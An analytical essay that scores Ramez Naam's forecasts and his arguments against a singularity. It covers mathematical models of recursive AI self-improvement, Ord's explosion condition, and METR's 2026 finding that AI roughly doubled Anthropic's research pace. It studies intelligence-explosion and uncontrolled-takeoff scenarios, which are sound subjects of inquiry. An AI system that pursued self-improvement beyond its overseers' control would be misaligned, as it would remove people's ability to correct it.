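# Ramez Naam's skepticism about the singularity: the arguments, the forecasts and how they have fared

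## What Naam claimed between 2005 and 2015, and how the claims can be scored

Ramez Naam is an American computer scientist and writer. He spent thirteen years at Microsoft where, according to a 2014 biography from the publisher GovExec, he held leadership roles on early versions of Outlook, Internet Explorer and the search engine Bing. Some of that work was in machine learning, so he had experience building products with AI when he later wrote that it had a long way to go. He has also written books on human enhancement and natural resources, and three novels about linked minds, and taught at Singularity University, which runs courses on fast-moving technologies.

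In February 2014 Naam published two blog posts about the "singularity", roughly the idea that minds greater than ours will soon transform the world. He accepted that machines can have such minds, but denied that they were close or that they would improve themselves explosively once they arrived. He had also been making forecasts for about a decade, on gene therapy, brain implants, solar power and the copying of minds into computers, so his forecasting record can be examined alongside his skepticism.

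### Two meanings of "singularity"

In the older meaning, which goes back to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the singularity is the point past which our existing models of the world stop working. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He argued that an intelligence greater than ours would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities, and that each round would take less time than the one before. Vinge built on the work of the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s had named this process an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that the first superhuman machine would be built before the end of the century.

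Vinge was unusually careful about the date because a colleague had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for the past thirty years. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. His thirty-year forecast ran out in 2023, and four years remain before 2030.

Vinge also tied the singularity less closely to AI than later users of the word did. Two of his four routes to superhuman intelligence run through people: intimate links between humans and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He thought this "intelligence amplification" was probably a much easier route than pure AI. Naam has written enthusiastically about both human routes, but his 2014 argument covers only minds that people write as software or copy from brains.

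The speed of the feedback is a separate question. The novelist William Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, defines a "hard takeoff" as one in which an AI makes ever more intelligent versions of itself and leaves human intellect far behind within minutes, days or weeks. In a "soft takeoff", people create a machine of about human level, and it improves gradually over years or decades. Hertling was replying to Naam, and agreed that a hard takeoff would not happen. But he imagined a single human-level machine turning into a whole civilization of fast copies over twenty years, simply because hardware gets cheaper, and thought the result would be unknowable and likely out of our control. If he is right, Naam could be entirely correct about speed and the result could still deserve to be called a singularity, Vinge's word for it.

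The newer meaning owes most to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam wrote that popular talk had drifted away from runaway feedback and toward "the creation of digital minds, period". Kurzweil's date for the singularity is 2045 "or somewhere around then", as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports it in *The Singularity Is Far*. Before then, Kurzweil expected a supercomputer to match the raw capacity of the human brain by about 2010, and a thousand dollars' worth of computing to match it by 2020. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. Naam's summary understates Kurzweil's version, which, as Scientific American retells it, ends with people fusing their minds with a machine superintelligence and becoming immortal.

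Naam calls a hard takeoff "almost certainly wrong". He fully believes people can build digital minds, since "Nothing about neuroscience, computation, or philosophy prevents it" and a mind is something that matter does. He would call their arrival a big deal but not a singularity, and he thinks building them will be harder than many people project.

### The books and the posts

Naam wrote his first book, *More Than Human* (2005), after a paper changed his mind about brain-computer interfaces (devices that read signals from the brain, send signals into it, or both). In 1999, he recalls in BookBrowse's *An interview with Ramez Naam*, a friend predicted that in ten years people would be walking around with electrodes in their heads, immersed in cyberspace. Naam scoffed, because the brain was incredibly complex and he doubted that researchers would come close to understanding it that well. He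 then read the paper, which described an experiment on a rat. Researchers had learned to recognize the firing of the rat's neurons as it reached for a lever that delivered water, and they disabled the lever so that the firing alone released the water. After a while, as Naam tells it in Gizmodo, the rat stopped moving its paws and got the water just by thinking.

Its thesis is moral more than predictive: on Naam's own website the summary is that we should embrace, rather than fear, the power to alter ourselves. Kirkus Reviews complained that the book was no analysis of how feasible or likely the specific changes were. Still, reviewers' accounts preserve three claims that one can at least try to check:

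- Gene therapy for weight control "isn't that far off", in the words of Publishers Weekly's *More Than Human*.
- The gene therapy that researchers were testing against Alzheimer's disease points toward techniques for boosting learning and memory, as Warwick, in *Make humans smarter*, reports.
- People will be able to "broadcast the inner states of our minds" the way they e-mail words, and the ability could scale to groups.

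The third has the firmest wording, and it is the only one of the three where the key phrase is Naam's own. None has a date. On the first, weight-control medicine did become a mass market some twenty years later, but the drugs mimic gut hormones and leave people's genes alone. (The publisher's synopsis, which Powell's reprints, also promises some forty extra years of life. That is sales copy, and I would not charge it to an author.)

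PopMatters' review of *More Than Human* found Naam persuasive on interfaces for paralyzed people but far too optimistic about genetic engineering. Ten years later, he had moved some way toward the reviewer's view. In a July 2015 Long Now talk, *Enhancing Humans, Advancing Humanity*, he expected preventing disease to be drastically easier than enhancing people, because changing one gene can stop some hereditary diseases, whereas improving intelligence or longevity would require fine-tuning hundreds.

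The novels *Nexus* (2012), *Crux* (2013) and *Apex* (2015) need more careful handling because they mix fiction with forecast. Their plot is about a nano-device that crosses the blood-brain barrier and lets people link their minds. That device is invented and shouldn't be scored as a forecast. But in April 2012 Naam called the idea "Not so far fetched" and pointed to real devices, from a team at Johns Hopkins and elsewhere, that cross the same barrier. Crossing it is only the first step, and reading or writing thoughts once inside the brain is a different problem. *Crux* also has a non-fiction essay at the back, which counts as a forecast. In it, Naam calculates that a supercomputer able to simulate a whole human brain at full speed should be on the market by roughly 2035 to 2040. The blog posts count as forecasts too, but their wording matters. When Naam writes, in a passage that Long Now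 quotes, that neural implants "could" give people multi-sense telepathy, he is claiming only that this is possible.

*The Infinite Resource* (2013) presents innovation as the way to overcome limits on energy, food, water and climate. Increment's *Interview with Ramez Naam, futurist, author, and energy tech investor* (2018) describes it as a blueprint for research, investment and policy. Naam began forecasting the price of solar power while researching the book. Of his forecasts, these can be checked against the best data.

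In March 2011, in Scientific American's *Smaller, cheaper, faster*, Naam extended a thirty-year trend in which solar modules got about 7% cheaper each year. He forecast that modules would cost just over 50 cents a watt in twenty years, and that solar electricity would reach 12 cents a kilowatt-hour, then the average US retail price, around 2020. Modules had reached 50 cents by April 2015, when Naam updated *Is Moore's Law Really a Fair Comparison for Solar?* (2011), although the cost of whole systems had fallen more slowly. His second forecast, in Energy Transition's *How cheap can solar get?* (2015), used a learning rate of about 16%, meaning that costs fall by that much each time installed capacity doubles. This was also too cautious. In *Solar's Future is Insanely Cheap (2020)*, Naam wrote that both forecasts were wrong, and that most of the second error came from counting only American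 capacity when the industry was global. With world capacity, the same data gave a rate of 36%. He settled on 30% and forecast that costs would halve by the time the world had 2,400 gigawatts of solar. The world had about that much at the end of 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached record 511 GW in 2025, says IRENA* (2026), some three years sooner than Naam's growth assumption implied, but costs had not halved. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) reports that the global average fell 36%, from $69 per megawatt-hour in 2019 to $44 in 2025, with no further drop since 2023. Capacity doubled twice over that period, so costs fell about 20% per doubling, the rate that the International Energy Agency had been using and Naam had criticized as too low.

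So Naam doesn't reject exponential trends in general, and he forecast one in solar prices. His solar forecasts were too cautious twice and then too optimistic. Because the errors run in both directions, they don't show a general bias that could be applied to his view of the singularity. He also based his solar forecasts on prices going back to 1980, whereas he based his view of how hard it is to design a mind on an analogy with computational chemistry.

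Naam's two posts about the singularity were guest posts on the blog of the science fiction writer Charlie Stross. The first was "The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears" and the second, which adds a mathematical model, was "Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye". Both were up by 15 February 2014, when SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) recommended them. Naam posted a revised version of the first on his own site on 12 May 2015, and *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a critique by the essayist Gwern, preserves quotations from the originals. The revision changed the worked example at the center of the argument but still concluded that there would be no takeoff. In the 2014 example, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. In the 2015 version, the successor is 40% more intelligent, and the gains after that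 are smaller.

Three days after the revised post, Naam published an article on brain interfaces, which he thought increasingly promising. In the July talk, the host asked whether superintelligent AI threatened humanity's existence, and Naam said no. He argued that software "almost never does anything well by accident", so an AI would be unlikely to stumble on a brilliant and harmful plan. He also argued that nobody develops anything really capable in isolation, so a lone rogue machine far ahead of everything else is implausible.

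### How to score the claims

By mid-2015, then, Naam was committed to at least these propositions about machine minds:

- They are possible in principle.
- They will not bootstrap themselves to godlike ability in a hard takeoff.
- They will not arrive "anytime soon", largely because hardly anyone has a reason to build them.
- Copying a human brain into a computer is possible too, and the hardware for it should exist by 2035 to 2040.

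Only the last claim has a date. The third is also harder to score because Naam usually uses "strong AI" to mean a system that reasons generally, is sentient (has experiences) and has a will of its own. Engineers might achieve general reasoning without the other two, so anyone scoring the claim has to say which part they are scoring.

Five verdicts cover the cases, all as of December 2026.

| Verdict | When it applies |
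|---|---|
| Held | Events have gone as Naam said they would |
| Partly held | The direction was right but the size or timing was wrong, or only part of a compound claim came true |
| Failed | Events have gone against the claim |
| Not yet due | Naam gave a date and it lies ahead |
| Too vague to score | Reasonable readers could not agree on what would settle it |

The 2011 solar forecast and the 2020 forecast of a halving both partly held. Naam's further forecast of one or two cents a kilowatt-hour in sunny places by 2030 to 2035 is not yet due. The claim that gene therapy for weight control "isn't that far off" is too vague to score, and the wording is a reviewer's. Claims that something won't happen soon are also hard to score, because they can fail on any day but can only be said to have held so far.

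This report scores a conclusion separately from the reason given for it. Naam was right to reject his friend's 1999 prediction that people would be living in cyberspace through electrodes by 2009. But part of his reason was that researchers would get nowhere near the necessary understanding of the brain, and he abandoned that view after an experiment on one rat. Someone who looked only at the outcome would have trusted the reason and been misled by it in the next forecast. The reverse also happens, when the reason is sound but something else makes the conclusion wrong.

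Forecasts are usually graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Naam gave no probabilities for the claims about AI, so a scorer would have to guess them, and the result would mostly reflect that guess. If "not anytime soon" meant a 20% chance of strong AI by the end of 2026, the score would be 0.64 if it arrived by then and 0.04 if it didn't. If the phrase meant a 2% chance, the scores would be 0.96 and 0.0004. Nothing in the posts favors one reading over the other, and Hertling, who read them closely, took Naam's view to allow for a singularity a hundred years off.

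## The argument that AI cannot improve itself explosively

Naam's case against a hard takeoff is mostly arithmetic, so readers can check much of it now. He answers Vinge's picture of ever-quicker generations by arguing that most interesting problems get harder faster than they get bigger. His main example is computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did when the field began in the 1950s, but chemists still can't model large molecules exactly. The Schrödinger equation becomes intractable beyond a few electrons, so they approximate. Even the fastest and least accurate approximations take work proportional to N², where N is the size of the system, so a molecule twice as big takes four times the work. Naam then supposes, "by analogy", that designing a mind is also an N² problem.

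### From 70% to 40%

Both versions of Naam's worked example start from an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. In the 2014 version, that AI designs a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. In the 2015 revision, the successor is 40% more intelligent than the first AI, and the next one improves on it by 19%. Later gains keep shrinking, so the total levels off at double the first AI's intelligence.

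Naam gives no reason for the change, but both figures come from the square root of 2, which is about 1.41. On an N² problem, twice the work gets a result 1.41 times as good. In the 2014 figure, 1.41 is the successor's score on a scale where the team scores 1, and that is about 70% of the AI's own score of 2. This can't be right, because by the same rule the team could only have designed a mind that scores 1, and the example starts with the team designing one that scores 2. The 2015 figure comes from multiplying 1.41 by the 2 that the team achieved, which gives 2.83, or 41% more than the AI's own score. Gwern's simpler objection to the 70% figure is that an AI can copy itself, so its successor is at worst its equal.

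### Baumbart's model

The corrected numbers match a model that Naam had already published in his second 2014 post. Paul Baumbart, a reader of the blog, had worked it out in a spreadsheet. Intelligence here means the ability to do AI research, and an entity of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. Creating a mind of intelligence I takes effort proportional to I^k, where k is the difficulty exponent. An entity of intelligence I gets through I times as much work as the first entity did, so it can afford a successor that is I times as hard to design. Taking the k-th root gives

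I(next) = 2 × I^(1/k)

Starting from I = 1, the model runs as follows.

| k | First three generations | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 8 | none |
| 1.1 | 2, 3.76, 6.66 | 2,048 |
| 1.5 | 2, 3.17, 4.32 | 8 |
| 2 | 2, 2.83, 3.36 | 4 |
| 3 | 2, 2.52, 2.72 | 2.83 |

The ceiling is the level at which an entity can design only its equal. Setting I(next) equal to I puts it at 2^(k/(k−1)).

Naam concluded that "Almost any non-linear difficulty in boosting intelligence means that no runaway occurs". The table supports him if a runaway means growth without limit, but the ceiling can still be high. At k = 1.1 the tenth generation is more than a hundred times as able as the first entity, and the ceiling is twenty times higher still. The starting factor of 2 is also an assumption. If the first entity could create a mind of intelligence 10, the ceiling at k = 2 would be 100 instead of 4. Gwern makes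 the general point that Good's and Vinge's arguments still hold if improvement eventually stops, as long as it stops somewhere above human intelligence.

The model also doesn't specify how long a generation takes, but a hard takeoff is a claim about days and weeks. With k = 1 and five years per generation, nothing would look explosive for a long time, whereas with k = 1.1 and one generation a day, the hundredfold gain would take ten days.

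Naam said that the curves include hardware the AI designs for itself but leave out new hardware supplied by the rest of the world. Gwern thinks the argument depends mostly on this assumption, because one could just as well say that each doubling of intelligence needs more computation than the last and that the AI then acquires it.

Even without extra computers, the ceiling depends on every generation getting the same amount of time and starting its design from scratch. Suppose instead that work accumulates, so that an AI that hasn't finished a better design today continues tomorrow. With k = 2, intelligence is then the square root of E, the total work done so far. E grows at a rate of √E, so E is proportional to time squared and intelligence is proportional to time. This linear growth has no ceiling, which would contradict Naam's "topping out" but not his conclusion that AI cannot improve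 itself explosively.

### Hard problems and approximate answers

Naam added two arguments in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the futurist George Dvorsky on the website io9. One concerned NP-hard problems, for which no known method solves every case exactly without the work exploding as the problem grows. Naam said that exponentially more computing power yields something like linear progress on these problems. Dvorsky answered that massive parallelism could make up for limited processing power. That reply is weak if the work really does grow exponentially. If each added city doubles the work of planning a route, a thousand times as many processors can handle only about ten more cities.

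Gwern's better reply is that the theorems concern exact answers in the worst case, while practical problems rarely involve the worst case or require an exact answer. The standard example is the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. People have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Naam did allow for approximation, and warned that an AI relying on it might make mistakes in designing its successor. But the AI can test a design before adopting it, so a mistake would delay the process and need not end it.

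Protein folding was one of the problems that Naam listed as still hard after decades of work, and it has since become the best test of his analogy. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a blind contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and the organizers regarded 90 as roughly comparable with laboratory results. AlphaFold learned from known structures to predict a protein's final shape without solving the Schrödinger equation or simulating the folding, so it avoided the calculation whose difficulty Naam was describing. He was right in 2015 that the problem was hard, but it failed as an example of a problem on which more intelligence and computing make little progress. The two other problems on his list, simulating how drugs behave in the body and designing new materials by computer,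 have had no comparable breakthrough, and AlphaFold needed many laboratory results, which other problems may lack.

A deeper problem with the analogy is that in chemistry N counts something, such as electrons. Nobody has shown that the difficulty of designing a mind depends on its intelligence the way the difficulty of modeling a molecule depends on its number of electrons. The exponent of 2 is therefore a guess, and the table shows how much the result depends on it.

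### Intel as a self-improving intelligence

Naam also pointed to corporations, which he wrote already have far more than human intelligence, and many of which work on increasing it. His favorite example was Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. Those processors then run the software that designs the next ones. This loop helped drive Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but the doubling time stayed roughly constant.

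This description was accurate, and the reason the pace stayed constant supports Naam more than he knew. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites an economic study which found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The doublings continued only because the industry added more people and money.

But Intel's engineers don't work faster when its chips get faster. In a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI does the engineering, so each doubling of chip speed also doubles the speed of the engineers. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year, the third six months, and infinitely many would happen within four years. Real factories would break the pattern long before then, and the model ignores the falling productivity that Thorstad describes. Still, we can't infer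 from Intel's record how a loop behaves when its researchers speed up too.

Naam also argued that the first smarter-than-human AI won't equal the tens or hundreds of thousands of minds that produced it, including those who worked on photolithography and metallurgy. Hertling agrees, and gives his own reason to expect slow progress. He imagines an AI that fills 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas to test for improving itself. Each idea takes ten hours of training, an hour of assessment and an hour of checks that nothing else has got worse. Testing them all takes 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years.

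The figure assumes that the AI can test only one idea at a time because there isn't enough hardware to run a second copy. If it could run a hundred tests at once, the round would take five days. Hertling expects this to become possible as hardware gets cheaper. On his version of Moore's law, the same AI needs 100 computers after ten years and one after twenty. He cites chess as a precedent, since perhaps a few thousand people play it very well, but millions of computers can run a program that beats them all. This is an argument for a soft takeoff, and Naam's difficulty exponent does little to weaken it, because copying a mind is far easier than designing a better one.

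### The later case for Naam's side

Thorstad has since made the most careful version of the case. He grants that machines may reach roughly human intelligence and disputes only the assumption that growth will then stay explosive over several orders of magnitude. Like Naam, he uses drug research as evidence. Naam had cited "Eroom's law" (Moore's law backwards), which describes the exponential slowing of progress in that field. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Sending in artificial fishermen doesn't help, because the remaining fish are still harder to catch. However, drug research also has to wait for trials in patients, and most software research doesn't.

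He adds that one bottleneck is enough to prevent explosive improvement. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the rest doesn't, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. He also cites a survey in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding.

That last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength. Progress that is linear in rating points is therefore exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and neither is obviously the right scale.

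Ord also sets out the condition that economists and AI researchers now use in place of Naam's exponent. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. With a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers one can run is proportional to A, and A then grows at a rate proportional to A^r, where

r = 1 + λ − β

The first parameter, λ, is at most 1 and falls as researchers duplicate each other's work. The second, β, measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth is faster than exponential if r is above 1, which requires λ to exceed β. If researchers never duplicate work, λ is 1 and β equals Naam's k in the version where work accumulates. The threshold is then k = 1, where Naam and Baumbart put it. Naam therefore had the right threshold but lacked evidence about which side of it AI research falls on.

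Ord then considers how long each trip around the loop takes. The curve can go to infinity at a definite date only if that time shrinks toward zero, which he thinks is highly unlikely. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but better training methods take months and a successor to today's chipmaking machines could take decades. This supports Naam's complaint, in the io9 debate, that a singularity ought to mean dividing by zero. Dvorsky answered that no one claims the curve goes to infinity, only that it gets very high fairly quickly. That concession looks small beside Ord's own example, in which AI makes research ten times faster, nothing else changes, and each year brings a decade of progress.

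### What happened once AI joined the research

For ten years there was almost no data on the dispute. The most direct test so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

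METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On the company's combined benchmark index, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guesses, with what it calls substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that estimate.

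Naam's central premise is that returns diminish too steeply for the self-improvement loop to gain speed. In his N² model, the gains shrink every round, from 41% to 19% to 9%, but at Anthropic they came faster as AI took on more of the work. Naam's model holds outside resources fixed, while Anthropic's computing power was growing. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR also saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration from going further, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

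Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Naive extrapolation has a poor record with curves of this kind. Thorstad, for example, recalls a famous 1960 model of population growth that forecast an infinite number of people by 2026. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, also judges that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. She reports that in its filing for a stock market listing that week, Anthropic had written only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

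Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the steps of the self-improvement loop separately, which helps to show where Naam's argument still has force. Better models now supply much more research labor than Davidson had expected. That labor has produced a roughly twofold speed-up without running into a shortage of computing power for experiments, which rules out the strongest bottleneck theories but not a later bottleneck. A given amount of research effort also seems to yield slightly more progress than he had thought. He considers an intelligence explosion more likely than he did before, but far from inevitable.

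METR has also tried to measure diminishing returns directly, by finding the budget above which human researchers become cheaper than an AI agent for the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the early results as underwhelming. They come from a contest to train a small language model quickly. Naam would expect roughly this pattern, in which an agent's returns flatten while people's keep rising, though newer models may do better.

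Naam's argument also keeps some force where the work calls for judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's measurements of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. That length had doubled every four months in the original data, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When models designed new evaluations for METR, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If people still have to supply the judgment, they are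 the slow tenth in Thorstad's bottleneck. Even an infinite time horizon would not settle the matter because, as Ord notes, it would mean only perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in the test.

Naam's claim that there would be no hard takeoff has held so far. No AI has gone from about human level to far beyond it in minutes, days or weeks, and the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled over about a year. His reason has only partly held. Ideas do get harder to find in many fields, but the steep exponent he took from chemistry doesn't fit a company whose progress sped up as AI did more of the research. We can't infer the true exponent from that doubling, either. Ord shows that growth measured over a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out, and people are still involved in the research at Anthropic.

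## Whether anyone would build general AI, and how soon

A takeoff of any speed has to start from an AI, and Naam thought even that was a long way off, for three reasons. First, he argued, nobody really knew how to build a sentient machine, since decades of AI theories had produced nothing that resembled one. Second, companies had nothing to gain from sentience, so they had no reason to pay for a research project of unknown length and uncapped cost. Third, a sentient machine would raise questions that no investor or university wanted to face, such as whether switching it off would be murder, and these would slow research "tremendously".

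All three reasons are about sentience, but Naam ended the post by saying that he saw no singularity for quite a long time. Vinge's singularity requires only superhuman intelligence, and a machine could design a better machine without feeling anything. Naam argued that nobody wants machines with feelings and a will of their own, but that isn't a reason to doubt that people would build machines capable of general reasoning.

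Naam came close to making this objection himself. He wrote that people once imagined a machine would have to be sentient to play chess, solve mathematical proofs, answer phone calls or recognize speech, and that they were wrong each time. He used these examples to show that useful software doesn't need to be sentient. They also suggest that general reasoning could arrive without sentience, in which case a lack of demand for sentience wouldn't delay it.

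Having a will is a harder case, because companies want some of it. Naam asked whether anyone would like a self-driving car that might refuse to enter certain neighborhoods. Hertling replied that a good self-driving car should, among other things, go around dangerous neighborhoods. The two behaviors are nearly the same, and whether they count as a fault depends on whose goals the car is serving. Hertling's other example was a customer service agent that has to please the customer while controlling costs. He called this "something like opinions and sentience", but the job requires only goals and flexible ways of meeting them.

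### Who paid for it

Hertling said there was "no lack of incentive" and pointed to billions of dollars going into general AI. His two big examples, the American BRAIN project and Europe's Human Brain Project, were poor because both were mainly efforts to study the brain. DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010 to build general AI, would have been a better example. Google had bought it in January 2014, a few weeks before Naam's posts. Naam had been looking for a commercial motive, but in December 2015, seven months after he revised the first post, OpenAI's founders announced a nonprofit laboratory that would advance digital intelligence "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

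OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The definition doesn't require sentience. Companies would have reason to pay for such a system because it could do most of the work they now pay people to do.

Heavy spending on AI followed. In *Two Hours of AI Optimism*, the outline of a March 2026 talk, Naam put the capital spending of the largest cloud companies at $650 billion a year. Much of that pays for data centers that serve today's customers, so not all of it is spending on general AI. But some laboratories now put that long-term goal ahead of sales. The economist Noah Smith published Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) on his blog and prefaced it with a post summarizing a podcast interview with Noam Brown of OpenAI. According to that summary, OpenAI's top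 priority by a wide margin is AI that can do AI research, ahead of models that sell.

Naam was right that general AI would be enormously expensive to build, but wrong that nobody would have a reason to pay for it. His argument about incentives therefore failed as a reason to expect little work on general AI. It still looks sound as a claim about sentience, and I know of no large laboratory that sells sentience as a feature.

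### Whether anyone knew how

In 2014 nobody knew how to build a general mind. Naam thought his friend Ben Goertzel's approach was very promising, but said that we wouldn't know until it worked. Hertling compared AI research to aviation. People had built and flown gliders for nearly a century before the Wright brothers, and powered flight became practical once they had an engine. He thought AI researchers might be building the wings and waiting for the engine. He added that sentience had evolved without anyone having a theory of how to produce it.

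This second point has held up well. The systems that have got furthest are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text and other data, and their builders still can't explain in detail how they work. Naam had treated the lack of a theory as a sign that success was far off, but engineers made a great deal of progress without one. Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence and that the least likely part of the work was done, though he runs OpenAI and has an interest in people believing this.

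The results from autumn 2026 are better evidence. OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), says it took them 88 hours. He recalls that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers.

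According to Smith's summary, Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing that AI can automate only short stretches of AI research. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleagues studied AI agents doing open-ended research and found them limited in creativity and judgment, though Narayanan thinks this could change soon. He also points to an Anthropic chart of automation in which the highest level, apparently full autonomy on a task, is still at 0%.

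Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but he doesn't dispute this kind of result. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says it is "totally wrong" to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because models lack basic learning abilities that people use on the job. Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck for a related reason. People can hand an AI work that they understand well enough to specify as a task, but much essential work lies between the tasks and is hard to specify.

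Naam's forecast of "not anytime soon" has held for nearly thirteen years if strong AI means a machine that can take over any skilled person's job, which is probably the definition he would choose. If it means general reasoning that beats experts at some of their hardest problems, strong AI arrived about twelve years after the forecast. In 2014, few people would have guessed that a machine could meet the second definition without meeting the first.

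### Whether ethics slowed it down

Hertling agreed that sentient AI would raise ethical problems, but noted that such problems hadn't stopped people from building nuclear bombs, bioweapons or the internal combustion engine. Laboratories have since begun to take some of Naam's questions seriously. Anthropic announced a research program on the welfare of its models in April 2025. That August it let two of them end a conversation in rare cases of persistent abuse. In November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every model it had publicly released, and to interview models before retiring them. Preserving the weights partly answers Naam's question about whether we can turn such a machine off, since the company can stop running a model without destroying it.

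There is no sign that any of this delayed a model. Anthropic has done the most visible work on model welfare, and METR found that the company's pace of improvement had doubled. The welfare measures cost little and don't interfere with training or selling models. A right for models to refuse experiments would interfere, but no laboratory has granted one.

Naam expected researchers to hesitate for fear of harming an AI, but the pressure to slow down came from people worried that AI might harm us. FQxI's *Could AI Become Conscious?* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI models' capabilities to improve more slowly, and that Altman said much the same later that day. According to Smith, people who want to "pace the frontier" are trying to stop AI from improving itself out of control.

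### An assistant that is "all artifice"

Naam made his best forecast about AI in his argument about incentives. He expected many people to want an AI secretary that could follow complicated instructions and deal with others on the user's behalf. He thought it wouldn't need to be sentient, and that we would probably prefer it to be "all artifice".

When he wrote this, his examples of successful AI were Google Search, online maps and Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show Jeopardy. None of them could take on an open-ended task. In 2025, Altman wrote that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day, and that agents capable of real cognitive work had arrived. The outline of Naam's March talk puts total spending on AI at more than $60 billion, up from near zero in late 2023. Users seem to value the assistants at far more than they pay for them. Naam's *Common AI Narratives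 are Wrong (Video and Part 1)* cites an estimate by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that in mid-2025 consumers got about $14 of value for each dollar of AI revenue, measured by how much one would have to pay people to give the product up.

As forecast, people want such an assistant, and it can carry out complex instructions. But it still needs more supervision than most people would expect to give a good secretary. The notes to Tech Overflow Podcast's *AI Is Already Better Than You Think with Ramez Naam* describe supervising and checking AI as the new baseline skill for knowledge workers.

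It is less clear whether people prefer artifice. Hertling once asked a conference audience who would like to be friends with Data, the android from *Star Trek*, and more than half raised their hands. He also expected lonely old people to want AI companions and some patients to choose an artificial psychologist. But he conceded that these uses require "at least the semblance of opinions", which is close to Naam's earlier point that many people want the semblance of sentience.

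The phrase "all artifice" also implies that the AI would not be conscious, but this part of the forecast is too vague to score because there is no agreed test for consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. Taylor Belrose (2026), who used to study the inner workings of AI models, long took it for granted that a sufficiently advanced one could be conscious, but now thinks this impossible, as *AIs are not people* explains. Software can be paused, copied and restored from a backup, whereas a living thing can never reverse the experience it accumulates. This difference is real, but people who think computation is enough for consciousness will ask why being copyable should prevent it. Naam is one of them, since he holds that minds can run on materials other than brains.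 On the other side, Cameron Berg discusses evidence that models may be conscious in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #4* (2026).

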